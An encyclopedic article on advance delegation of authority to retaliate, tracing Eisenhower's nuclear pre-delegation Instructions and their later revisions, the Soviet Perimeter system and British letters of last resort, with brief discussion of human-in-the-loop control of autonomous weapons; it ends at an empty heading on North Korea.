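# Authority to retaliate granted in advance to allies and automated systems

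## What is pre-delegation, and why would a state use it?

Pre-delegation is authority to use force that a leader grants in advance and that holds only under conditions the leader has stated. The leader is the delegator, and the delegate may be a military commander, an allied government or a machine. Leaders have done this for as long as they have sent people to fight beyond the reach of a messenger, but the best-documented modern form is American and nuclear. In 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wrote to the general who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and its long-range bombers. They told him that President Eisenhower had authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or by someone empowered to act for him. The Office of the Historian has published the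 text, with many passages still secret, as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The public first saw that wording in 1998, when a research centre obtained the memorandum and the Los Angeles Times reported it in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

A president who signs a pre-delegation order keeps the legal power to order a nuclear strike but gives up the final review before someone else orders one. He decides in peacetime how to respond to an attack he has to imagine, and somebody else later decides whether actual events match it. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), describe this as authorising military action without knowing exactly when and how anyone will use the authority. Much depends on the words "urgency" and "clearly" in the 1959 text, and the general judges whether both apply.

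### Succession, devolution and automation

Pre-delegation gives someone a single power, with conditions, while succession transfers the whole office. If an American president dies, the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 pass the office to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the cabinet members in the order their departments were created. Feaver and Geers doubt that succession could keep pace with a nuclear attack, which might kill or cut off most of these people at once. They also doubt that more than a handful of the potential successors would be ready to run a nuclear war.

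Devolution of command is a military version of the same idea: the secretary of defense replaces the president as commander, and the highest-ranking officers follow. It stands on shaky legal ground, and it has a nasty practical flaw. Suppose the radio link to a missing official comes back and then fails again. Two people may now each believe, in good faith, that they are in command. Feaver and Geers call this the problem of "multiple presidents". They prefer pre-delegation because the elected leader keeps the legal authority, can make the conditions as tight or as loose as he likes, and can take control back when communications return. (The last advantage is shakier than it looks. Later in the same chapter they concede that handing authority back in the middle of a fast crisis would be difficult.)

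Automation removes the person who checks the conditions. An officer with advance authority can still hold fire in a strange situation, but an automatic system, once switched on, carries out its fixed rules even when they do not fit the case. An AI agent, a system built on a learned model that chooses its own steps towards a goal, differs from both. It can adapt more than fixed rules allow, but its delegator has less idea beforehand of what it will do. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told the US Senate that a launch system with no human in it had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. He argued that people add risks to the system but can also catch mistakes.

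Two standard terms describe how much of that chance remains when a machine fires the weapon. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each use of force. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Only the second is pre-delegation to the machine, because the weapon fires if the person does nothing.

The Pentagon's 2023 definition of autonomous weapons covers those that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a supervisor can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't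 Need an Overhaul* criticizes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Authority to fire and the ability to fire

A commander may have permission to use a weapon but not the means, or the reverse. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), Narang (2019) bases his account on the means. He argues that every nuclear state at some point cedes the ability to use its weapons, whatever it has decided about the authority to use them, and that states differ mainly in when they do so.

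A device called the permissive action link separates the two. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes it as a cryptographic combination lock on a nuclear weapon. It guards against enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and allies, who were the original worry. President Kennedy signed a memorandum on such locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had written that the equipment would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons during tension or combat. According to Bellovin's *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, the first models were five-digit mechanical locks, while the latest take six or twelve digits and disable the warhead after too many wrong tries. However, Narang notes that experts have only ever credited the locks with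 delaying use.

A general who has the president's letter but no code for the locked warhead has authority he cannot use. A British missile submarine crew, by contrast, has all the information it needs to launch and could physically do so without the prime minister's approval. Pre-delegation is meant for a day when nobody can reach the leadership to ask for a code, so the delegate needs both the authority and the ability to launch. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander will therefore also be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. The crews can check that the order is genuine in form, but not that the president was really out of reach.

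### Always, never, and under civilian control

Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has argued since the early 1990s that political leaders want three things from a nuclear arsenal and cannot fully get all of them.

Nuclear weapons must *always* work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a devastating surprise attack. Feaver reasons that an enemy who believed a single well-planned attack could leave the arsenal useless would have a strong incentive to strike first and early in a crisis. The weapons must also *never* detonate by accident or without a proper order, because a single detonation might set off an exchange that nobody could stop. Safeguards against this include coded authentication of launch orders, permissive action links, and sensors that block a warhead from detonating unless it has gone through the exact spin and altitude changes of a real flight.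 The third demand is civilian control, which governments expect to be stricter for nuclear weapons than for ordinary ones. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*.

Pre-delegation helps ensure that a state can "always" retaliate, because if an enemy kills the president, someone else already holds a valid order. The first drawback is that it becomes harder to ensure that weapons are "never" used by mistake or without authority. More people can fire, and any of them may be confused in battle, wrongly believe that contact has failed, or interpret their permission too broadly. General Curtis LeMay, who built up the Strategic Air Command, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers report that he later believed he had gained that authority in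 practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes, he would destroy them before they left the ground, which would be a first strike rather than retaliation.

In the same chapter, Feaver and Geers list civilian control among the benefits of pre-delegation, because civilians write the conditions, and also among the drawbacks, because a general ends up making the decision. These claims can both be true because they compare pre-delegation with different alternatives. It improves civilian control if the civilians are dead and a general would have inherited command anyway, since the general is still bound by their instructions. But it weakens civilian control if the president is alive and could reach a telephone in ten minutes. Much therefore depends on how strictly the delegate reads the words about time and circumstances.

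Feaver divides nuclear command into hardware (the locks), software (the rules, including who has the codes) and "wetware" (the people), and he thinks the people matter most. Locks don't restrain a delegate who can already open them, so only the rules and his own character hold him to a strict reading of his authority. Refusing to delegate also carries a risk, which Feaver calls the "paradox of control": tight restrictions push subordinates to invent workarounds that their superiors don't know about or don't fully understand. A leader who delegates nothing on paper may find that officers have made their own arrangements, with no written limits.

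### The reasons for delegating

Feaver and Geers identify three features of nuclear war that pushed leaders towards pre-delegation (speed, surprise and the specialised nature of the technology), and they apply all three to cyber operations. The usual case for pre-delegation also includes fear of decapitation and the wish for credibility, though the five reasons are not equally good.

The most familiar reason for pre-delegation is speed, since an attack may be over before anyone can ask the leader for a decision. This argument is strong for defensive weapons such as air-defence missiles, which have only a short time to intercept an attack. It is weaker for retaliation, because a submarine that the enemy cannot find can wait for an order. However, a commander whose weapons are exposed does not have that time and may feel that he has to fire them before they are destroyed.

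In January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy a book of existing advance authorisations. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes their purpose as ensuring that the country "could not be caught by surprise". But the possibility of surprise also makes the conditions for retaliation harder to write, because a leader who cannot clearly imagine the attack cannot clearly specify the response, and so has to leave the delegate more latitude than is comfortable.

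Specialised knowledge, taken alone, looks like the weakest reason for pre-delegation. If only trained officers understand the weapons, leaders have good reason to ask their advice, but they have reason to hand over the decision only when there is no time to ask.

States have the fewest alternatives to pre-delegation when they face decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. In a 1978 study quoted by Feaver and Geers, the Defense Science Board wrote that a president who was in Washington when the attack came could command the forces until it killed him or try to escape, but not both. A government could try to build communications that survive any attack, but this would be ruinously expensive and might not work, while a signed instruction costs almost nothing, at least in money.

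A state might also pre-delegate to make its threat of retaliation more credible. According to a writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, most strategists hold that deterrence depends on retaliation being certain in all circumstances. An instruction that still works after the leader's death seems to provide that certainty, provided the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. The American instructions stayed highly secret for many years, so any deterrence they produced in that time must have come from suspicion. Feaver and Geers see no clean solution, because revealing a little about the system helps to deter the enemy, but revealing a lot helps the enemy work out how to defeat it.

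### Interception, counterstrike and six limits

Leaders delegate interception more readily than counterstrikes, to machines as well as to officers. *Interception* stops an incoming weapon, or malicious computer traffic, without striking the sender. A *counterstrike* uses force against the attacker or the source of the attack. In 2012 the US Department of Defense allowed weapons under human supervision to intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases and vehicles. Feaver and Geers point out that nuclear air-defence warheads would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, while offensive ones would have exploded on enemy soil, with far more pressure to escalate.

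The word "defence" does not settle whether a government has authorised defence or retaliation, and the better test is where the force lands. In 1958 James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed draft instructions that let commanders defend themselves against all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese bloc territory. Lay observed in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that this met the definition of defence, but that with long-range weapons it "may become equivalent to retaliation".

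Readers can compare grants of authority using six limits: trigger, attribution, timing, target, means, and reporting or recall. A hypothetical order to a ship's captain contains all six.

> If a missile or aircraft closes on your ship to attack, shoot it down without asking for permission. If a weapon has hit the ship, and you have tried every radio circuit for twenty minutes without an answer, you may attack the vessel or shore battery that fired it, provided your own sensors tracked the weapon back to that launcher. Do not attack anything else, or anything inside a harbour. Use your guns and your two armed helicopters, not your long-range missiles. This permission starts when you leave port and ends when any headquarters answers you, or at midnight on the 30th. Report each attack the moment a circuit opens, and call back any helicopter that has not yet fired.

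The first sentence could come from any navy's rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how its forces may fire. It covers interception, and its *trigger*, the event that must occur before the captain may act, is loose, since something only has to be closing on the ship. The trigger for the counterstrike is a hit followed by silence. Silence is poor evidence by itself, since radios also fail for ordinary reasons. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs required their commander to try all available means of communication before he could assume an attack on the United States.

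*Attribution* is the finding of who carried out the attack, and with what confidence. The captain has to identify the launcher but not the government behind it. That is enough to shoot back at the launcher, but far from enough to bomb a capital. Eisenhower's commanders had to identify a country, because they could retaliate only against "the enemy identified as responsible".

*Timing* covers when the authority starts and when it ends, or *lapses*. The start is usually simple, but the lapse can cause problems. The American authority lapsed once a commander could reach the president or someone empowered to act for him. The captain's authority lapses when "any headquarters" answers, so an enemy could end it by faking a reply, and a garbled reply would leave the captain unsure whether it had lapsed.

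*Target* is what the delegate may hit, and *means* are which weapons the delegate may use and how many. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft authorisation of February 1957 that combined the two, allowing only "such size and numbers of weapons" and "such military targets as are necessary". The commander would have judged what was necessary. The captain instead gets a list, which is safer if its author guessed the situation correctly but useless if the battery that fired is inside a harbour.

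*Reporting or recall* lets the delegator regain control. The 1957 draft required an immediate report to the president, and the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn his manned retaliatory forces that they might have to turn back before reaching the target area. Helicopters and bombers can turn back, but a ballistic missile will still arrive even if contact returns a minute after launch and the authority lapses.

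## What did the American nuclear instructions permit, and what limited them?

Eisenhower began with air defence, allowing commanders in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against an air attack on the United States, its territories, or the coastal zones where the military identified approaching planes, according to Lay's summary of the order two years later. War plans at the time called for thousands of air-defence weapons against Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Eisenhower seems to have found this decision fairly easy. In the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that Eisenhower thought nuclear use "a very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit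 only military forces.

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider order, the Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons. It added defence against attacks from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. But it had no effect until the Defense Department had written detailed Instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved them. He had accepted a version of the Instructions by early 1959, subject to later revision, and late that year he approved separate instructions from the Joint Chiefs to the main commanders. The last revision of the master text dates from 12 May 1960.

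### Who would read the Instructions, and who could use them

Part of the delay came from a dispute between the two departments, which Eisenhower heard in June 1958. He objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that the need to respond quickly might require more delegation. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was sure the Instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. To keep the Instructions secret, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, each certifying that he had shown the text to nobody else (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Officials were to make only three copies of the next draft.

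Eisenhower also insisted on wording that required a commander to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had struck the continental United States, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that he wanted to reduce the risk of "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself and wanted Gates to meet the commanders in person so that they all shared the same understanding of the letter and spirit of the Instructions.

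More officers could be given the authority than the six or seven who read the instructions. Lay quotes the 1957 Authorization as allowing it to be passed down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. Eisenhower evidently saw the danger in this. The National Security Archive reports, from the record of a December 1958 meeting, that he said nobody should pass the authority to a lower commander, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

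### What the six limits required

The trigger was a major attack. Burr lists the scenarios in the Instructions:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack by missiles, bombers or other aircraft on a major American force
- a major assault in an area abroad that major American forces occupied
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

According to Wellerstein's summary, an early draft of the Authorization ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks or in defence of minor forces. But "major" could be interpreted broadly. Lay noticed that the August 1958 draft of the Instructions cited one submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater as an example of an attack. Elsewhere, the same draft defined an attack as an assault big enough to pose an immediate and vital military threat.

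The largest gap in the instructions was that, apart from the reference to missiles, the scenarios for forces overseas did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself. (General Lauris Norstad held that post and was also NATO's commander, so the allies had a stake in his authority.) Burr finds that Eisenhower had reservations about this but thought it fitted his idea of deterrence. NATO also planned at the time for early nuclear use in any large war in Central Europe. The omission therefore looks more like a policy that Eisenhower disliked but tolerated than a drafting mistake.

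The instructions allowed retaliation only against the enemy identified as responsible, but they were less strict about identifying the attacker in defence. The August 1958 draft let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country might carry out such an attack, a practical question that summer, when American marines were ashore in Lebanon.

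Someone had to authenticate an attack before a commander could retaliate. The Joint Chiefs told SAC to rely on procedures the president had approved, according to the text from the Office of the Historian. The Atlantic commander could assume an attack once every communication channel had failed, but he had to identify those channels in advance, according to the parallel memorandum from the same office. Silence on those channels therefore meant both that he couldn't reach anyone and that the country had probably been hit.

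The Instructions did not demand the same effort to reach the president in every case. Bundy's summary of 1964 covers an updated version that Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's, and it separates four emergencies:

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What may he attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from the air or space | Not if the delay would stop him preventing it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
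| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would stop him preventing it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Yes, with every effort that is consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

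The words about preserving his command gave a general in Germany more discretion than they might suggest, because an officer who believes the enemy is about to destroy his headquarters can reasonably stop trying to telephone for authorization.

The target rule was firmer. Lay had worried in 1958 about a draft that let commanders hit attacking forces inside bloc territory, whereas six years later Bundy wrote emphatically that a battle overseas did not justify an attack on the Soviet Union. Either somebody had tightened the text or Bundy was describing it in broad strokes. (The two versions also overlap, since a Soviet army in East Germany was inside the bloc but outside the Soviet Union.)

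The early drafting about "necessary" weapons and military targets probably meant much less for retaliation. Ellsberg (2009), a RAND Corporation nuclear-war analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the general war plan Eisenhower approved had a single target list, however the war began. The list included 151 "urban-industrial targets", meaning cities. If SAC's commander retaliated by carrying out that plan, he would not be judging what was necessary. Burr, writing for the National Security Archive, considers the link between the plan and the Instructions unclear, but points out that such a massive plan would have defeated Eisenhower's wish to avoid doomsday.

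Recall and reporting were the weakest controls because both required communications, and the authority took effect when those communications failed. By then, SAC's planners were also counting on intercontinental missiles and submarine-launched Polaris missiles, which nobody could recall after launch.

### What is still secret

The available copies are heavily censored. The government withheld three of the nine pages of the Joint Chiefs' memorandum to SAC and six of the eleven pages of the one for the Atlantic. It removed four of the nine pages, and the subject line, from the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. In all three memoranda, the instructions on retaliation include a paragraph headed "Operational Limitations". It is blank in the copies for SAC and Europe, and in the Atlantic copy it breaks off partway through the first sentence. Readers can therefore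 see that limits on retaliation existed, but not most of what they were.

The 23-page master text, which a declassification panel released in 2001, also has deletions. Burr believes the Defense Department's representative opposed full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect. The deleted passages may restrain commanders more than the public text does, or give them more freedom.

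### Where the limits slipped

Ellsberg gives the most troubling account of how the Instructions were used. In 1959 and 1960 he belonged to a task force that studied nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, who led American forces in the Pacific. Felt let the team talk to anyone and see anything. Ellsberg learned that Felt had passed his own emergency authority to officers below him. If they lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii during a crisis, they could act much as Felt could if he lost contact with Washington.

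According to Ellsberg, the link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, and so did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific. An outage alone did not entitle anyone to fire, because the written instructions also required an attack. But outages were so common that requiring a loss of contact added almost no protection. The decision therefore depended on whether an officer had correctly judged that an attack was under way, and an officer who took silence as a sign of attack could be misled by an ordinary radio fault. The Joint Chiefs had warned commanders to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

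At Kadena Air Base on Okinawa, Ellsberg watched pilots rush to ten fighter-bombers, each assigned a 1.1-megaton bomb and ready to take off within ten minutes. Regional commanders, rather than SAC, controlled more than a thousand such aircraft within range of Russia and China. In a 1977 press report, Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve nuclear-armed planes in 1960 and felt he could order them into action. A major ranks far below the commander of a numbered air force, the lowest level in the 1957 Authorization.

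Ellsberg's account is first-hand, and he was telling it publicly by 1977, but it is still one man's recollection of secret orders. He also dates Eisenhower's delegation to 1958, about a year before the Joint Chiefs' instructions to individual commanders. The major's belief shows what one officer thought he could do, not what Felt had told him he could do. The belief still mattered, because a limit does not restrain someone who sincerely thinks he has permission to act.

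General LeMay told the presidential commission in 1957 that he was ready to strike first. His remark does not show anyone breaking the Instructions, because Eisenhower had not yet approved them, and General Thomas Power had taken over SAC by the time its copy was ready. *Winning armageddon*, a study of LeMay's years at SAC, presents his position as pre-emption: he would strike only once the enemy was clearly preparing a surprise attack. Robert Sprague, who helped lead the commission, recalled in an interview with WGBH that he told Eisenhower SAC's planes could not retaliate if they had only tactical warning, meaning warning that an attack was already on its way. None of the military men in the room contradicted him. If Sprague was right, a bomber commander might not want to wait for the trigger in the Instructions, because by then he might have lost the bombers he needed to retaliate.

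Ellsberg recalls that the official plans also provided for pre-emption, and that the Joint Chiefs thought it more likely than retaliation after a successful surprise attack. Unlike in LeMay's version, the president was supposed to order it.

### Why three presidents kept the Instructions

In January 1961, soon after Kennedy took office, Ellsberg briefed Bundy on Felt's arrangement. That month Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy did not change the Instructions, and they stayed in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

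In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told other officials that pre-delegation was not in the American interest. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he thought only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But fourteen months later, Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions on McNamara's recommendation. The published documents do not explain why McNamara made that recommendation. The most likely reason is that he still had no better way to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the president or cut him off from his forces.

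The 1964 discussions also showed that the lapse could be unclear, because it depended on who had authority to act for a missing president. An aide's notes from a March 1964 meeting between Johnson and the Joint Chiefs list the president, the vice president and then McNamara, in that order. Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the country had no vice president at the time and that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. A commander could therefore have taken orders from McNamara while someone else was the lawful president.

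The instructions were not public, and during the 1964 election campaign Johnson denied that commanders held any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct himself.

### The Furtherance revision of 1968

By 1964 the Instructions were code-named Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings mostly about Vietnam, Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, met Johnson in the Cabinet Room and proposed three changes to the Instructions. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) summarize the discussion in about a page.

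Under the existing orders, if the president was dead or missing and someone attacked the United States, commanders were to carry out a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. Clifford proposed that the response should target one country or the other, and that it could be limited, since the attack might be small or accidental. He also proposed that commanders answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of the nuclear ones the plan called for. Each commander would also receive the instructions and a separate summary of agreements with foreign governments, so that he could check whose consent he needed. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs present agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

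The old plan relied on officers to carry out the orders, though Burr calls the response nearly automatic. The Soviet Union later built a partly automated system, Perimeter. The American plan was dangerous because it left the officers so little to decide. On a literal reading of the plan, a missile launched by mistake from one Soviet base could have led to the destruction of China.

These notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, which named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation. The History News Network describes another document from the Johnson years, under which American forces would have struck the whole Sino-Soviet bloc except Yugoslavia if the president was missing after a Soviet surprise attack. Bundy may have used "the Soviet Union" as shorthand, or he may have described the Instructions but not the war plan commanders would have used to carry them out. Burr isn't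 sure which plan Clifford meant.

China may have been included among the targets because the 1964 instructions apparently gave commanders no explicit order to spare it. From the early 1960s the war plan let the president withhold attacks from particular countries, so a commander acting in the president's absence would have had cruder options than the president.

The revision stopped commanders from answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons on their own authority, and it made identifying the attacker much more important. Under the old orders a commander hardly needed to know whether the Soviet Union or China had fired, because he was to strike both. Now he had to decide which to strike, quite possibly with his communications cut and his sources of intelligence destroyed. The released papers don't define a "limited response", so he may also have had to decide how large it should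 be.

In the orders that followed in November, the Joint Chiefs dealt with Felt's problem by setting rules for sub-delegation rather than banning it. They spelled out how "personal authority" would pass to others if the heads of SAC, the European and Pacific commands or the continental air defences were unavailable. Most of these rules are still not public.

### After 1968

The Instructions outlasted Johnson's presidency. On 9 August 1974, the day he became president on Nixon's resignation, Gerald Ford signed a memorandum putting into effect emergency nuclear instructions that the State Department's *Editorial Note* traces to Eisenhower. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, later found indications that pre-delegation continued at least until the late 1980s.

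The evidence after that is thin. When the first documents came out in 1998, a Clinton administration official refused to comment, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation had survived or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it. *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, a congressional study in *The President and the Bomb*, concluded that the president may legally delegate that authority to subordinate officers.

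A December 2017 email from US Strategic Command, which now runs American nuclear forces, hints that nuclear authority passes by presidential succession. The email, described in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026), bases that authority on the laws that determine who may exercise the powers of the presidency. But a lawyer could have written much the same in 1959, when Eisenhower's pre-delegation was in force.

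## How have states arranged retaliation for when their leaders are dead or cut off?

Eisenhower's Instructions left the decision to a handful of generals and admirals, who would have had to judge the situation for themselves. Four other states have made different arrangements. The Soviet Union left the decision to a few duty officers in a bunker, after machines had checked most of the conditions. A British prime minister decides in advance and records the decision in a letter. North Korean law orders a strike under a prepared plan, and the country's constitution allows its leader, Kim Jong Un, to delegate. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, gave its missile and drone units general instructions. It is the only one of the four to have fought a war under such an arrangement, after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader on 28 February 2026.

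### Perimeter

Soviet leaders of the early 1980s feared that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow in about six minutes, as Beudot recounts in the essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Soviet policy at the time was to launch on warning, firing as soon as radars and satellites reported incoming missiles. The Perimeter system, which the military first tested in 1984 and put on duty in 1985, made it possible to wait for actual explosions before firing.

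The journalist Nicholas Thompson learned how it worked partly from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) gives the sequence:

1. In a crisis, officials switched the system on.
2. Sensors around the country monitored ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors registered an attack, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders.
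4. If it could not reach them, authority to launch passed to officers in a concrete bunker deep underground.
5. If the officers decided to retaliate, they fired command missiles, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to any nuclear missiles that had survived.

Switching Perimeter on granted the authority to retaliate. Beudot at one point describes the system as permanently on alert, which would make the grant continuous, but also lists advance permission among the conditions for firing. The trigger was stricter than the American Atlantic commander's because Perimeter needed physical evidence of explosions as well as silence, so a broken radio link alone could not have set it off.

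Attribution was much weaker. A seismic sensor can detect that a warhead has exploded near Moscow but not who launched it, and neither ABC News nor Beudot describes any step for identifying the attacker. The missiles would have gone to targets across the United States. Beudot writes that Soviet leaders also worried about a sudden attack by China. A Chinese strike that silenced Moscow would have met the same conditions as an American one. In 1968, Clark Clifford had persuaded Johnson to remove a similar fault from the American plan.

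#### How automatic was it?

The Soviet military also considered a version called Dead Hand, in which a computer would have ordered the launch instead of the officers. Hoffman told ABC News that they rejected it. Many people now use the name for Perimeter itself. The argument is therefore about how much the officers in the bunker could really decide.

According to Beudot, who cites Hoffman's book, Yarynich called the officers a "last layer of sanity" who might refuse to fire even during a real attack, because they saw no point in it if half the globe was already gone. Hoffman has called them a "human firewall" and insists that the system "wasn't fully automatic", but he doubts that they would have refused. He thought a well-drilled crew whose short checklist was complete "would naturally push the button".

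Soviet officers' behavior outside Perimeter supports Yarynich up to a point. In exercises, many of those who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it. When an accident once put Soviet forces on high alert, all but one of the officers either did nothing or called to ask whether the order was genuine. Perimeter removed that check because its command missiles would have sent the order directly to the weapons, bypassing the crews at the silos. The Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1985, and Beudot puts three duty officers in the bunker, so a check that had involved hundreds of people would have depended on three people refusing.

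Those three would also have had nobody to call. When the decision reached them, they would have known that the leadership had authorised the system, that sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow did not answer. Perimeter's designers had left them few reasons to refuse, and they might have had no other information with which to challenge the checklist. Hoffman's doubt therefore seems better founded than Yarynich's hope, although nobody has seen a crew face the choice.

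#### Did it relieve the pressure to launch early?

Bruce Blair, who was among the first to write about Perimeter in the early 1990s, and Hoffman agree that it was meant to relieve the pressure on a Soviet leader to launch on warning. A leader who saw missiles on a screen would have minutes to choose between firing, perhaps at a false alarm, and waiting, perhaps until he was dead and his missiles were wrecked. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that someone else would retaliate if the attack was real. Hoffman described the leader's reasoning to ABC News as "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." Both superpowers had serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983. Blair concluded that relieving the pressure made a Soviet launch on false warning less likely, and that in a sense this "made everyone safer".

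The leaders' condition made the problem worse. Leonid Brezhnev dreaded having to order a retaliatory strike, and Konstantin Chernenko spent much of his time in power in a hospital bed, according to Beudot. Soviet secrecy also fits the explanation. Perimeter could deter the United States only if the Americans knew about it, and some Americans who have since proposed a similar system for their own country would make theirs public. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. However, Hoffman and others told ABC News that the Soviets hid it because they feared the Americans would try to disable it.

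The evidence that Perimeter was meant to make leaders more patient is stronger than the evidence that it did. It could have that effect only if a leader trusted it more than he trusted launch on warning, which Russia never gave up. Blair said in 2009 that both Russia and the United States still had a launch-on-warning posture. His argument also depends on the officers obeying. If they were as free to refuse as Yarynich believed, a frightened leader had less reason to rely on them and more reason to launch while he still could.

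In 2009, Hoffman saw signs that Russia had begun shutting down parts of Perimeter, while Blair believed its status was essentially unchanged.

### The British letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander may open it only after concluding that the attack has happened and that nobody with authority is left to give orders. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

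No prime minister's letter has become public, but published accounts usually list four possible orders: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States. An order to retaliate leaves the commander to decide only whether the conditions hold, while "use your own judgement" gives him more freedom than Eisenhower gave any of his generals. An order not to retaliate delegates no authority, but an enemy can still be deterred because it cannot know which order the prime minister chose.

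The commander of a hidden submarine can spend days listening for a government before he opens the safe containing his orders. A false radar warning in London is unlikely to mislead him, because by then he will know whether the government has answered. Soviet leaders did not have this advantage, because their capital was exposed.

Identifying the attacker is harder, because the prime minister may write the letter years before the attack and cannot know who will carry it out. If the letter orders retaliation, the commander must work out who attacked, possibly from a few radio broadcasts picked up at sea. A letter could name likely enemies or give targets for each, but no outsider knows whether any letter has done so.

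The letters also give a civilian more personal control than the American Instructions did, because the prime minister decides alone and no general revises the text. Officials found faults in Eisenhower's drafts by arguing over them, but nobody reviews the prime minister's letters. A prime minister who writes an ambiguous sentence may therefore never learn of it, and the commander who reads it will have nobody to ask.

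### North Korea's law and its constitution

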